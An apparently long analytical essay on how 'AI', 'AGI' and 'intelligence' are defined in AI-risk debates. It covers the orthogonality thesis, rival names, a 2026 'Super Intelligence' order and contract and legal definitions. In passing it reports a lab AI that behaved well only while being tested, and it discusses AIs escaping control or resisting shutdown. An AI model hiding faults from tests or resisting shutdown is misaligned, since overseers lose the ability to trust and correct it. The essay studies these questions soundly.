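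Even the phrase "AI risk" can cover less than it seems to. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the subject, complained that many people who used it had a fairly narrow range of scenarios in mind. A newcomer reading the Singularity Institute's public material would learn to use "AI risk" for that range. Writers also disagreed about whether AI included a human brain scanned into a computer neuron by neuron. Material for a broad audience sometimes counted it, while Yudkowsky once discussed it as an alternative that a person nervous about AI might prefer. People who agreed that AI risk was the most important problem in the world could therefore disagree about whether scanned brains would add to that risk or help avoid it.

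One of Alexander's commenters described another slide, this time about probability, which had come up in several conversations. Someone implies that AGI will probably transform everything within five or ten years. When the commenter objects that this is overconfident, the other person replies that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves study. The commenter agrees, and the other person goes back to talking as if the transformation were likely. People call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a castle whose owner lives in a courtyard, the bailey, and retreats to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. Alexander suggested that some of this apparent inconsistency may come from confusing different people with one another, since researchers hold different opinions.

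### When "intelligent" is the disputed word

Two people can use "AI" for the same future machine but have different ideas of what makes it intelligent. The Munk Debates podcast invited Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell to debate whether the quest for "true AI" was one of the great existential risks of our time. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a LessWrong post, they spent much of the debate on the nature of intelligence.

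Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. On this view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, and that it is very hard to write down everything we mean by "good" in a single formula.

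According to the post, Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals. The post suggests that Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. If we stop using the word, we can ask whether a system with Russell's property but not Mitchell's could exist, and whether it would threaten us.

That is a better question, but the post probably goes too far in treating the original disagreement as one about words. Mitchell was talking about common sense, and understanding an instruction is an ability. She may have believed that a machine capable enough to be dangerous would also understand what its users wanted, and would therefore do it. A commenter agreed that such a machine would understand but doubted that it would therefore comply. An AI might see exactly how its instructions differ from what people meant and still not correct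 its own goals to match. Similarly, children often discover that they want something different from what their parents wanted them to want, and stick with their own desire.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned the suspicion of equivocation into a precise objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, roughly as follows:

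1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. He named it after lines at right angles, with intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph of possible minds.

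Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when read charitably, but that these readings use different senses of "intelligence". Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. This is general intelligence like ours, but more of it. When he defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to a given end, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

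One premise of the argument is that a system with enough general intelligence would escape control. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that any amount of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. It doesn't follow that a system with enough general intelligence to escape can have any goal, because the second premise is only about instrumental intelligence. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the rest of it might lead the system to give up a terrible goal.

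The obvious fix is to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. They doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a poor way to spend a life. A system that greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

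If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon find it hard to see where the danger comes from. AlphaGo has superhuman instrumental intelligence at Go and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out, for instance, that it can't win if somebody cuts off the electricity. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep asking which battle matters and may decide to lose one to win the war. A machine that can redefine its problem like the general seems to have more than instrumental intelligence.

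They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". Risk researchers suppose that it could reach thoughts such as these:

- I cannot win at Go if somebody turns me off.
- I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances of winning.

Yet apparently it could not reach these:

- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.

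Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out so much about what is relevant would not extend that reasoning to ethics, since that limit seems arbitrary to them.

They consider two further assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. In that case, they say, risk researchers should state and defend this assumption. The second is that the machine could discover that its goal was wrong and have no motivation to change it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs a substantial defence. They also point out that anyone who relied on it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

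They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, though they say they may be mistaken and think the subject deserves study. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### The replies

Müller and Cannon's paper prompted a long discussion on LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. Several commenters thought it misread the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals, not thoughts. On their reading, AlphaGo+++ could have every thought on the list, including the ethical ones, and still care only about Go. A commenter who believed in objective moral truth agreed, saying that an AI might work out that making paperclips is wrong, but that this alone gives it no reason to behave differently.

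Another commenter tried to show what this would be like from the inside. In the example, you learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that one game of Go will decide whether the prisoners go free or suffer for ever. You would bribe your opponent, protect yourself until the game was over and seek all the power you could get. You would understand what other people mean by honourable play, but you wouldn't let it stop you from winning. The example makes the behaviour easier to imagine, but the player still has an ordinary human goal, rescuing the people they love, so it doesn't show that a mind could care only about Go, for its own sake.

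The commenters also offered counterexamples. One was AIXI-tl, a mathematical description of an agent that would be superintelligent and would never change its goal, though it would need far too much computation to exist in our universe. Müller and Cannon had already replied in their paper that AIXI cannot revise its goal, so it doesn't show what a machine that *could* reflect would do. But AIXI-tl does suggest that a system can be extremely capable without reflecting on its goal, which is what the other side's argument requires. The commenters' other counterexample was human beings. Adolf Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana and the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who spent years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, all had general intelligence, and each pursued a very different goal for a long time.

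In a fuller reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He expects that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, but he doubts that it would often change that goal.

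Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to. It will normally make more paperclips if it keeps its current goal, so it doesn't switch.

An AI would usually keep its final goal, but there are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash a paperclip-maximising machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine agrees because this will result in more paperclips, so it changes its final goal without gaining any ethical insight.

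Häggström also explains why the line between thoughts AlphaGo+++ can accept and thoughts it can't need not be arbitrary. More intelligence can make a false thought *harder* to accept, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. One of Müller and Cannon's ethical thoughts was that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, that thought is false, because the killing doesn't change the number of wins. In the LessWrong discussion, Müller and Cannon said they meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Then the machine could see that the thought is true and still not care. The two sides were already arguing about different senses of "intelligence", and they were also using "utility" in different senses.

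Much of Häggström's reply would fail if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. This is the possibility that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent being can learn them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. The paperclip machine might then abandon its goal. Häggström admits that his argument is slightly circular here, since he assumes that a stable goal like paperclip maximisation is possible.

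He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. If *q* is the probability that it is true and *r* is the risk of catastrophe if it is false, the overall risk is at least (1 − *q*)*r*. Even if *q* were one half, the overall risk would be at least half of *r*. It could be higher, because an objectively correct morality might not favour human survival. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that such a morality would require turning all available matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure, which is very unlikely to be human brains.

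Häggström credits a middle position to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine that revises its goals might continue until it reaches one that survives further reflection. The orthogonality thesis suggests that almost any goal could survive, and the Tall Order suggests that only one would, but the number could be somewhere in between. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. Each might drop many confused beliefs and still prefer their own country, because that preference came from history rather than a mistake in reasoning.

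### Can one sense carry both premises?

Instrumental intelligence need not be narrow, though it sounds that way because Müller and Cannon's main example is a program that plays Go. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is also instrumental, and it requires success in many environments. A system with enough of that ability would have to understand electricity, laws, people and probably ethics, since all of these affect whether its plans succeed. This definition seems general enough for the singularity claim and, because it doesn't specify the system's goals, neutral enough for the orthogonality thesis, so risk researchers can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout their argument.

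But the repaired argument proves less than some of them want. The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligent machine *could* have a terrible goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers of a motte-and-bailey, in which they defend the claim that intelligence and goals can in principle vary independently, and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. A hundred coin tosses could likewise all come up heads, but the possibility alone doesn't make that outcome worth worrying about.

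Müller and Cannon also made the singularity claim stronger than it had to be. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligent AI think it *could* escape control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon replied that they had meant "definitely", but that perhaps the argument didn't require it.

Once both premises are weakened, we can no longer dismiss the danger just because the machine is clever. The size of the danger depends on which goals engineers' methods tend to produce, how stable those goals are, and how well people could correct them. Another commenter observed that the usual arguments apply only to machines that have an explicit formula for scoring outcomes and keep it as they improve themselves. A language model has no such formula that anyone can read off, so the paperclip machine may represent it poorly.

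### Evidence has to count for both sides

People who separate today's AI from the feared AI have to decide how much they can learn about one from the other. Sceptics and risk researchers can both be tempted to change their answer to suit the evidence. A risk researcher might say that a chatbot's good behaviour proves nothing about a superintelligence, then cite a chatbot's bad behaviour as a warning. A sceptic might dismiss the bad behaviour as a quirk of a primitive program, then cite the same program's failures as a reason not to worry about its successors.

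A little probability theory shows why this is inconsistent. Let *s* be the chance that the feared system will resemble today's models closely enough for their record to be informative. Suppose that, if it does, we would have a 90 percent chance of seeing a clean record if the feared system is going to be safe, and a 30 percent chance if it is going to be dangerous. If it doesn't resemble them, the chance of a clean record is 60 percent either way. A clean record then multiplies the odds that the feared system is safe by

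(0.9*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)) / (0.3*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)).

We can do the same calculation for serious misbehaviour, with the chances 10, 70 and 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but any similar set would show the same pattern:

| Chance *s* that the record is informative | A clean record multiplies the odds of safety by | Misbehaviour multiplies the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
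| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The more the feared system differs in kind from today's AI, the less we can infer about it from today's AI behaving well or badly. Someone who chooses a low *s* to discount years of helpful chatbots must use the same *s* when a chatbot does something alarming. Likewise, someone who insists that superintelligence would need a completely new invention can't treat the chatbot's clumsiness as evidence of how that invention would behave.

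If AI must become much more reliable before it can threaten anyone, today's failures still suggest that it isn't yet a threat. This point about timing was the main complaint of the machine-learning researchers in 2016, and someone can accept it while thinking that the eventual system would be extremely dangerous.

We may also learn more from a particular observation than from the overall record. When a model deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name, we learn little about a system that would never misread one. Alexander mentions a laboratory AI that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and went back to its faulty behaviour afterwards. It was a simple system, but its behaviour suggests that hiding a fault from a test doesn't require great intelligence, so a far more capable system could plausibly do it too. Equally, a weak system may behave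 well only because it can't do anything worse. Such reasons for weighing observations differently are legitimate if people would apply them whichever way the evidence came out.

Alexander had called AGI a "new class of actor", and another of his commenters asked how steady progress on existing systems could produce something completely new. Alexander replied that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, so more of the same may be enough to produce abilities that look new. That answer commits him to a fairly high *s* for the way AI learns. It leaves open how much we can learn about motivation from today's models, since he thought motivation might depend on structures that they lack.

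### What people would still disagree about

If sceptics and risk researchers stopped saying "AI" and "intelligent" and referred instead to either present language models or a system that could outplan humanity, they would no longer need to argue about whether a paperclip maximiser deserves to be called intelligent. Much of their disagreement over whether AI is brittle or dangerous would also disappear, because present models can be brittle while a system that could outplan humanity would be dangerous.

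Norman and Alexander would still disagree about whether more general learning programs lead to that system or it needs something nobody has discovered. The progress of language models since 2021 supports Alexander's view on breadth, but it hasn't settled whether lasting learning and long-term goals will come the same way.

Russell and Mitchell could still disagree about whether a machine that understands what people want will act accordingly. Language models have become good at understanding what people want, but whether a much more powerful system would act on that understanding is a question about training, and agreeing on a definition of "AI" wouldn't settle it.

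Acemoglu and Alexander would still have different priorities. So would two machine-learning researchers who both expected human-level machines in 40 years but disagreed about when to begin safety research. One might think it far too early to start now, while the other might think the research could take all 40 years. Their disagreement depends partly on how much anyone can usefully do before knowing how the machine will work.

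## Would different names help?

Seth Herd proposed "strong AGI" as a name for the system that poses the central danger, but kept looking for a better one. He thought "sapient AI" was too vague, "sentient AI" suggested feeling more than understanding, and "artificial individuals" would soon get shortened back to "AI". He eventually preferred "superhuman entities" (SHE).

Herd hoped a good name would lead people to ask first whether they would worry about an AI that acted on its own and had every human mental ability and more. He thought the answer was obviously yes, so they could then argue about whether anyone would build it. That might help with people who have been picturing a better chatbot, but it would do little for those who already picture the machine as Herd does and expect it to be obedient.

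### Ability, effects or properties

Some names, such as "high-level machine intelligence" (the term in Grace's survey) and Bostrom's "superintelligence", refer only to ability. Neither implies that the machine has long-term goals. Both apply only to a machine that is good at nearly everything, so they exclude one that is better than every human at hacking and propaganda but bad at most other work.

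Karnofsky's "transformative AI" means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term suits a grant-maker who wants to know how much is at stake, but it is less useful to an engineer, who can't tell from examining a new model whether it will transform society.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith chose properties instead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he wrote about "APS" systems, which have three features:

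- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

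Carlsmith's definition of an APS system doesn't require the system to be general or to keep learning. A language model whose weights never change after training could meet this definition, but it would not be a strong AGI in Herd's sense, because Herd's system teaches itself about new topics.

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies. The description is fairly precise, but the name could also refer to a good weather model. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor of Wired, complained in a 2025 column in the Taipei Times that people in the industry toy with using "AGI" and then switch to vaguer phrases such as "powerful AI".

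Other proposals divide up the AI that already exists. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, suggests "Zeitgeist AI" for the loose public use of "AI", which can cover statistics, apps, robots and even the internet. A German report from 2022 found that public offices often described projects that used conventional software as AI. A name for this habit might help to stop it by making it clear when a politician promises to invest in AI without having decided what to buy.

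Rehak's other categories are less helpful. He classes all existing systems, including language models, as "domain-specific", and describes AGI as having consciousness and emotions. By that description, an unconscious machine that seized control of every power grid would not count as AGI, however general its abilities.

### One sentence, four names

The choice of name can change what a warning means. If "AI" has its Zeitgeist sense, the warning that "AI could escape human control within ten years" covers events like one in 1988, when a student called Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended. People who give the warning today don't mean events of that kind.

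"Could" is vague too, so suppose it means a chance of at least 5 percent. We can then replace "AI" with four of the names:

| Name in place of "AI" | What would have to happen | Evidence to look for now |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outdo workers at every task, and people lose control of them | Progress in robotics as well as software |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as industrialisation did, and people can't steer or stop it | Economic growth, employment, the pace of research |
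| APS system | A system with Carlsmith's three features gets out of control | Tests of hacking, persuasion, planning and obedience |
| Powerful AI | Software of Nobel standard that works alone for weeks gets out of control | Original research, and the length of tasks that models can finish |

A program that was brilliant at computer security, copied itself onto thousands of machines and defeated every attempt to delete it would make the sentence about APS systems true if it also planned and understood what power would bring. The sentence about high-level machine intelligence would not yet be true as long as people were still better at mending pipes. Clumsy robots are therefore a good argument against only the second sentence.

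"Transformative AI" causes a different problem. If the escaped program wrecked the world economy, that would make it transformative, and we would know only afterwards that the warning had been about this program. The warning could also come true without any particular machine escaping, if companies and governments handed over decisions to many separate systems until they could no longer take them back. Economic statistics could give some early sign of that, but a laboratory test of one model probably would not.

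Forecasts also depend on which kind of system a name refers to. The chance that a certain kind of system escapes within ten years is the chance that somebody builds one, multiplied by the chance that it escapes if they do. If a forecaster puts the chance that someone builds an APS system at 60 percent, and the chance that it then escapes at 20 percent, the overall chance is 12 percent. The same forecaster might put the chance that someone builds a superintelligence with Carlsmith's three features at only 20 percent, but the chance that it then escapes at 50 percent, which makes the overall chance 10 percent.

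These invented figures are consistent. The first total can't be lower than the second, because every escape by such a superintelligence is also an escape by an APS system. But suppose one researcher says the risk of escape is 20 percent once "the AI" exists, and another says it is 50 percent. They will seem to disagree even if they both share all of this forecaster's opinions.

### The case against "AGI"

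Lichfield's column shows how much the meanings of "AGI" had diverged by 2025. The journalists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose seemed to mean AI that could match people at almost any single mental task. Amodei and Sam Altman meant AI that could do work worthy of a Nobel Prize, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind meant a machine that thinks like a human in all respects. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AGI had to operate in the physical world, and Elon Musk thought it had to be smarter than the smartest human.

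Altman, Amodei and Musk expected AGI, or something like it, within a couple of years. Hassabis and LeCun thought it was at least five to ten years away. Some of that gap may come from real disagreement about the technology, but Hassabis and LeCun had also chosen targets that sound harder to reach.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this problem the illusion of consensus. "AGI" has become so familiar that people assume they share a goal, so they never discuss what the goal should be. The paper doesn't treat researchers' disagreements about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean as a defect, because they reflect different values and people can argue about them openly. Definitions of AGI involve values too. When OpenAI measures AI by "economically valuable work", it is choosing which human activities matter.

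The paper adds that people dispute "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "strong AI" in similar ways, so a synonym wouldn't fix the problem. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals instead. This is mainly an argument against AGI as a goal, and it is weaker when applied to warnings, because a safety researcher may need a word for a system that nobody should build, even if nobody knows its details yet. But the illusion of agreement can affect warnings too. Two people might sign the same letter about AGI when one is worried about paralegals losing their jobs and the other about human extinction.

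The computer scientist Julian Togelius goes further, although he has written a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025) argues that nobody can define the term usefully. AGI can't mean a system that solves every possible problem, because the "no free lunch" theorem rules that out. If it means a system that is good at the kinds of thinking people are good at, we have to decide whether falling in love or making a carbonara counts as thinking.

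Togelius then tries the best definition he can think of. An AGI would do perhaps 90 percent of economically important tasks, apart from physical ones, about as well and as cheaply as an average professional, with very little instruction. He rejects this too, because the tasks that matter to the economy change. Machines have taken over the work of monks who copied manuscripts, typesetters and human spellcheckers, so he concludes that, taken literally, the definition means we have reached AGI several times already.

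That conclusion seems too strong, since copying manuscripts was never close to 90 percent of mental work. But he is right that the definition needs a date. He objects that if it refers to the tasks of January 2025, AGI will mean something else next year. Nobody can test a definition that includes every task people will ever find valuable, because we would have to wait decades to see what those tasks were.

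The definition tied to a fixed date deserves more consideration. Statisticians have the same problem with inflation, because people keep buying new things. They handle it by pricing a fixed basket of goods and announcing when they change the basket. A test based on the work people did in January 2025 would still be the same test in 2035, though it would tell us little about jobs that don't exist yet.

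Togelius is more persuasive about how people use the word "AGI". "AGI will arrive by 2030" may make one listener think of robots and another of a godlike being, when the speaker only meant a language model that writes very good programs. The word also suggests a single event, with different rules before and after. A few definitions even assume an answer to whether AGI can be controlled. According to Togelius, the physicist David Deutsch thinks a true AGI can be disobedient. By that definition, a machine incapable of disobedience wouldn't be an AGI, so evidence from such machines would be irrelevant to whether AGI can be controlled.

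His advice is to replace "AGI" with something more precise every time. Amodei's essay is one of his examples of how to do it.

### The case for keeping it

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes argues that people need some name for the feared system in order to discuss it, and he doesn't much mind which. He prefers "AGI" because he finds that most people take it to mean roughly what he intends. In this usage, "general" must mean "not specific", as in "Boston has nice weather in general", rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. A machine can therefore be an AGI without being able to solve every possible problem, which answers Togelius's first objection.

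Byrnes also finds faults in the alternatives. LeCun prefers "human-level machine intelligence", but the machine might think a thousand times faster than a person and have no sense of smell, so the phrase needs several corrections. Byrnes finds "high-level machine intelligence" acceptable, but says nobody knows what he means by it. "Transformative AI" doesn't distinguish a better version of today's AI from something like a new species. Yudkowsky suggested reading "general intelligence" as short for "Significantly More Generally Applicable Intelligence", and Byrnes's only complaint is that "SMGAI" isn't catchier.

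Byrnes was writing in 2022, when fewer people used the term "AGI", and his claim that most people understand it is harder to accept now. Two years later, Herd complained that readers couldn't tell whether it meant a language model or a superintelligence. Still, none of the rival names has done better with the public, and anyone who writes a long argument can define "AGI" on the first page. The confusion is worst in headlines and conversations, where nobody has room for a definition, but a new name would need one there too.

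### Why a new name would probably drift

Over time, people tend to apply names for ambitious technology to things that already exist. "AI" began as the name of a goal, and people now use it for table-booking software. Goertzel and his colleagues introduced "AGI" for the original goal, and within about twenty years some researchers were applying it to GPT-4.

Part of the reason is commercial, since a company gains if customers believe its product is the impressive thing they have read about. But names can also drift without any dishonesty, because most people learn a word from examples and never read the definition. If engineers build a model that keeps learning but has no long-term goals, it will have half of what Herd meant by "strong AGI". Some people will call it "strong AGI" anyway, and newcomers will then learn the term from this model.

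The meaning of a technical name is less likely to drift, because companies are unlikely to use a phrase like "agentic planning and strategic awareness" in advertising. But such names are also too awkward to catch on in ordinary conversation, as Byrnes found with "high-level machine intelligence".

The choice of name matters if it changes how people judge a machine, and there is some experimental evidence that it does. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, used different terms for software that makes decisions about people. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. The experiments were about ordinary decision-making systems, so they didn't test whether a different name would make people more or less afraid of losing control of AI.

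### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The stated reason is that the technology has far exceeded what people imagined when they coined the old term. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the aim as improving AI's public image, at a time when 71 percent of people in one poll wanted stricter limits on the technology.

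When Trump announced the change, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a meaning. Tom's Hardware warned in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that the new use could be confused with the scientific one.

According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, the new term "Super Intelligence" for now has the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence". That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter plausibly qualifies, so American officials have to describe it with almost the same word Bostrom used for a machine that could outthink humanity.

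Other people still use the word in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to ban "artificial superintelligence", with prison terms of up to twenty years (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The American government now promotes "Super Intelligence" while Congress considers a bill to ban "superintelligence".

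The order also gave a presidential adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, though only Congress can adopt one. Arnold & Porter note that a new definition could matter more than the new name, because a broader or narrower one would change which products existing laws cover.

The name has meanwhile become a sign of political loyalty, and some listeners learn more from it about the speaker than about the machine. In late November Trump complained that a Fox News presenter had said "artificial intelligence". He claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his own term, "super intelligence", mandatory, but didn't explain for whom. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, who promised to "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who endorsed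 the phrase.

The disagreement over words has done less harm in diplomacy. When Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in September, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November. Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". According to the Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that it respected the American wording, but kept saying "artificial intelligence".

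Both governments nevertheless announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Negotiators with a list of dangers like this don't need to agree on a name for the technology. They may still disagree about whether a particular event belongs on the list, but a shared name wouldn't settle that.

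### Names in contracts and laws

A contract is a harder test for a name, because money depends on whether the name applies. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights once AGI arrived. The companies then needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows their attempts to find one.

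OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work but doesn't specify who should measure that work. A later agreement reportedly used the $100 billion profit test, which accountants can check. But profit is a strange measure of general intelligence, because a narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might pass the test. A highly capable general system might also fail it if competitors had driven down the price.

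In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. People who can't agree on a definition often turn to a judge, since they may still be able to agree on who that should be. Microsoft also made less depend on the verdict by keeping its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever was earlier.

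OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause in April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to it continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel and the duty to announce AGI are gone, and concludes that the concept now matters almost entirely as a story. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. Even so, two firms with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in whether AGI had been reached chose to tie their agreement to fixed dates instead.

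The European Union avoided the word from the start. Its AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Rehak objects that no existing system is general-purpose in any meaningful way, although people can apply language models in many settings. Regulators can apply a numerical threshold without settling that argument. Under guidelines from 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its maker has to assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents.

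A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the network by the number of text fragments it is trained on, and then by six. A network with 100 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the higher limit. With 20 trillion fragments, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the limit. The two models would probably behave almost identically, but the limit is still useful because a company can work out in advance which side it will be on. The Sanders and Casar bills use the same figure for a temporary pause on advanced AI, which is separate from their permanent ban on superintelligence.

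Counting operations works well for identifying dangerous systems only if danger comes from very large training runs. That has been a reasonable assumption about language models, but it would fail in the "foom" scenario that Byrnes describes, because a program that needs so little computing power could stay below both European limits. Lawmakers could choose these limits because they knew roughly how companies build today's leading models, something that people worried about AGI in 2011 could not have known.

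## Could anyone make AGI friendly before knowing how it would be built?

In 2011 the Singularity Institute was trying to work out how to make AGI safe before anyone knew how to build it. Holden Karnofsky thought this was premature. In the call that opens Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation* (2011), he compared the work to designing Facebook before people used the Internet, or even before the computer existed. Someone writing Facebook's privacy rules in 1930 would not have known what a user account was, so most of the rules would have been about the wrong things.

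Jaan Tallinn accepted the comparison up to a point. He wanted tools such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that nobody could say how useful such a tool would be so long before anyone needed it. But he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10 percent or more, so he didn't see this as an ordinary engineering project. He compared it to having a terminal disease, when a patient looks for a cure even if it's a bad time to look, because doing nothing is much worse.

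Tallinn compared their situation to trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, replied that this comparison assumed they knew more than they did. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the steps they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs can't do much to help a bomb squad that may or may not be coming, and should work on other important problems.

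Tallinn's argument multiplies the stakes by the chance that early research would help. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills all seven billion people, and early research would prevent one such disaster in 10,000. The research then saves 70,000 lives on average, which would easily justify a small institute. But the one in 10,000 is invented, and any other figure would be too. If Amodei was right that early work could set off the bomb, the research might cause more disasters than it prevents, and then higher stakes would make it look worse.

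Karnofsky looked for a way to test the institute's ideas without waiting for AGI. He said that if its staff had unique insights into the subject, they should be able to produce and sell something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn thought this was like demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. That is a fair point about the ultimate goal, but donors still had little except the researchers' own judgement of whether the work was good.

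### Would better tools make the work pointless?

Karnofsky gave his main reason for waiting in an email of 15 June 2011. If knowledge won't be useful until the very distant future, he wrote, somebody will probably have built a tool by then that produces it far more efficiently. He thought people working on problems that only arise once society can build AGI were "almost guaranteeing" this outcome. If a tool made researchers a hundred times as fast, ten years of work in 2011 would save them only about five weeks.

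Six days later he gave two examples. One was an AI that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and would quickly surpass everything the institute had written. The other was an AI for psychology and social science, which might show that a theory of Friendliness would have almost no effect on what the eventual builders of AGI did.

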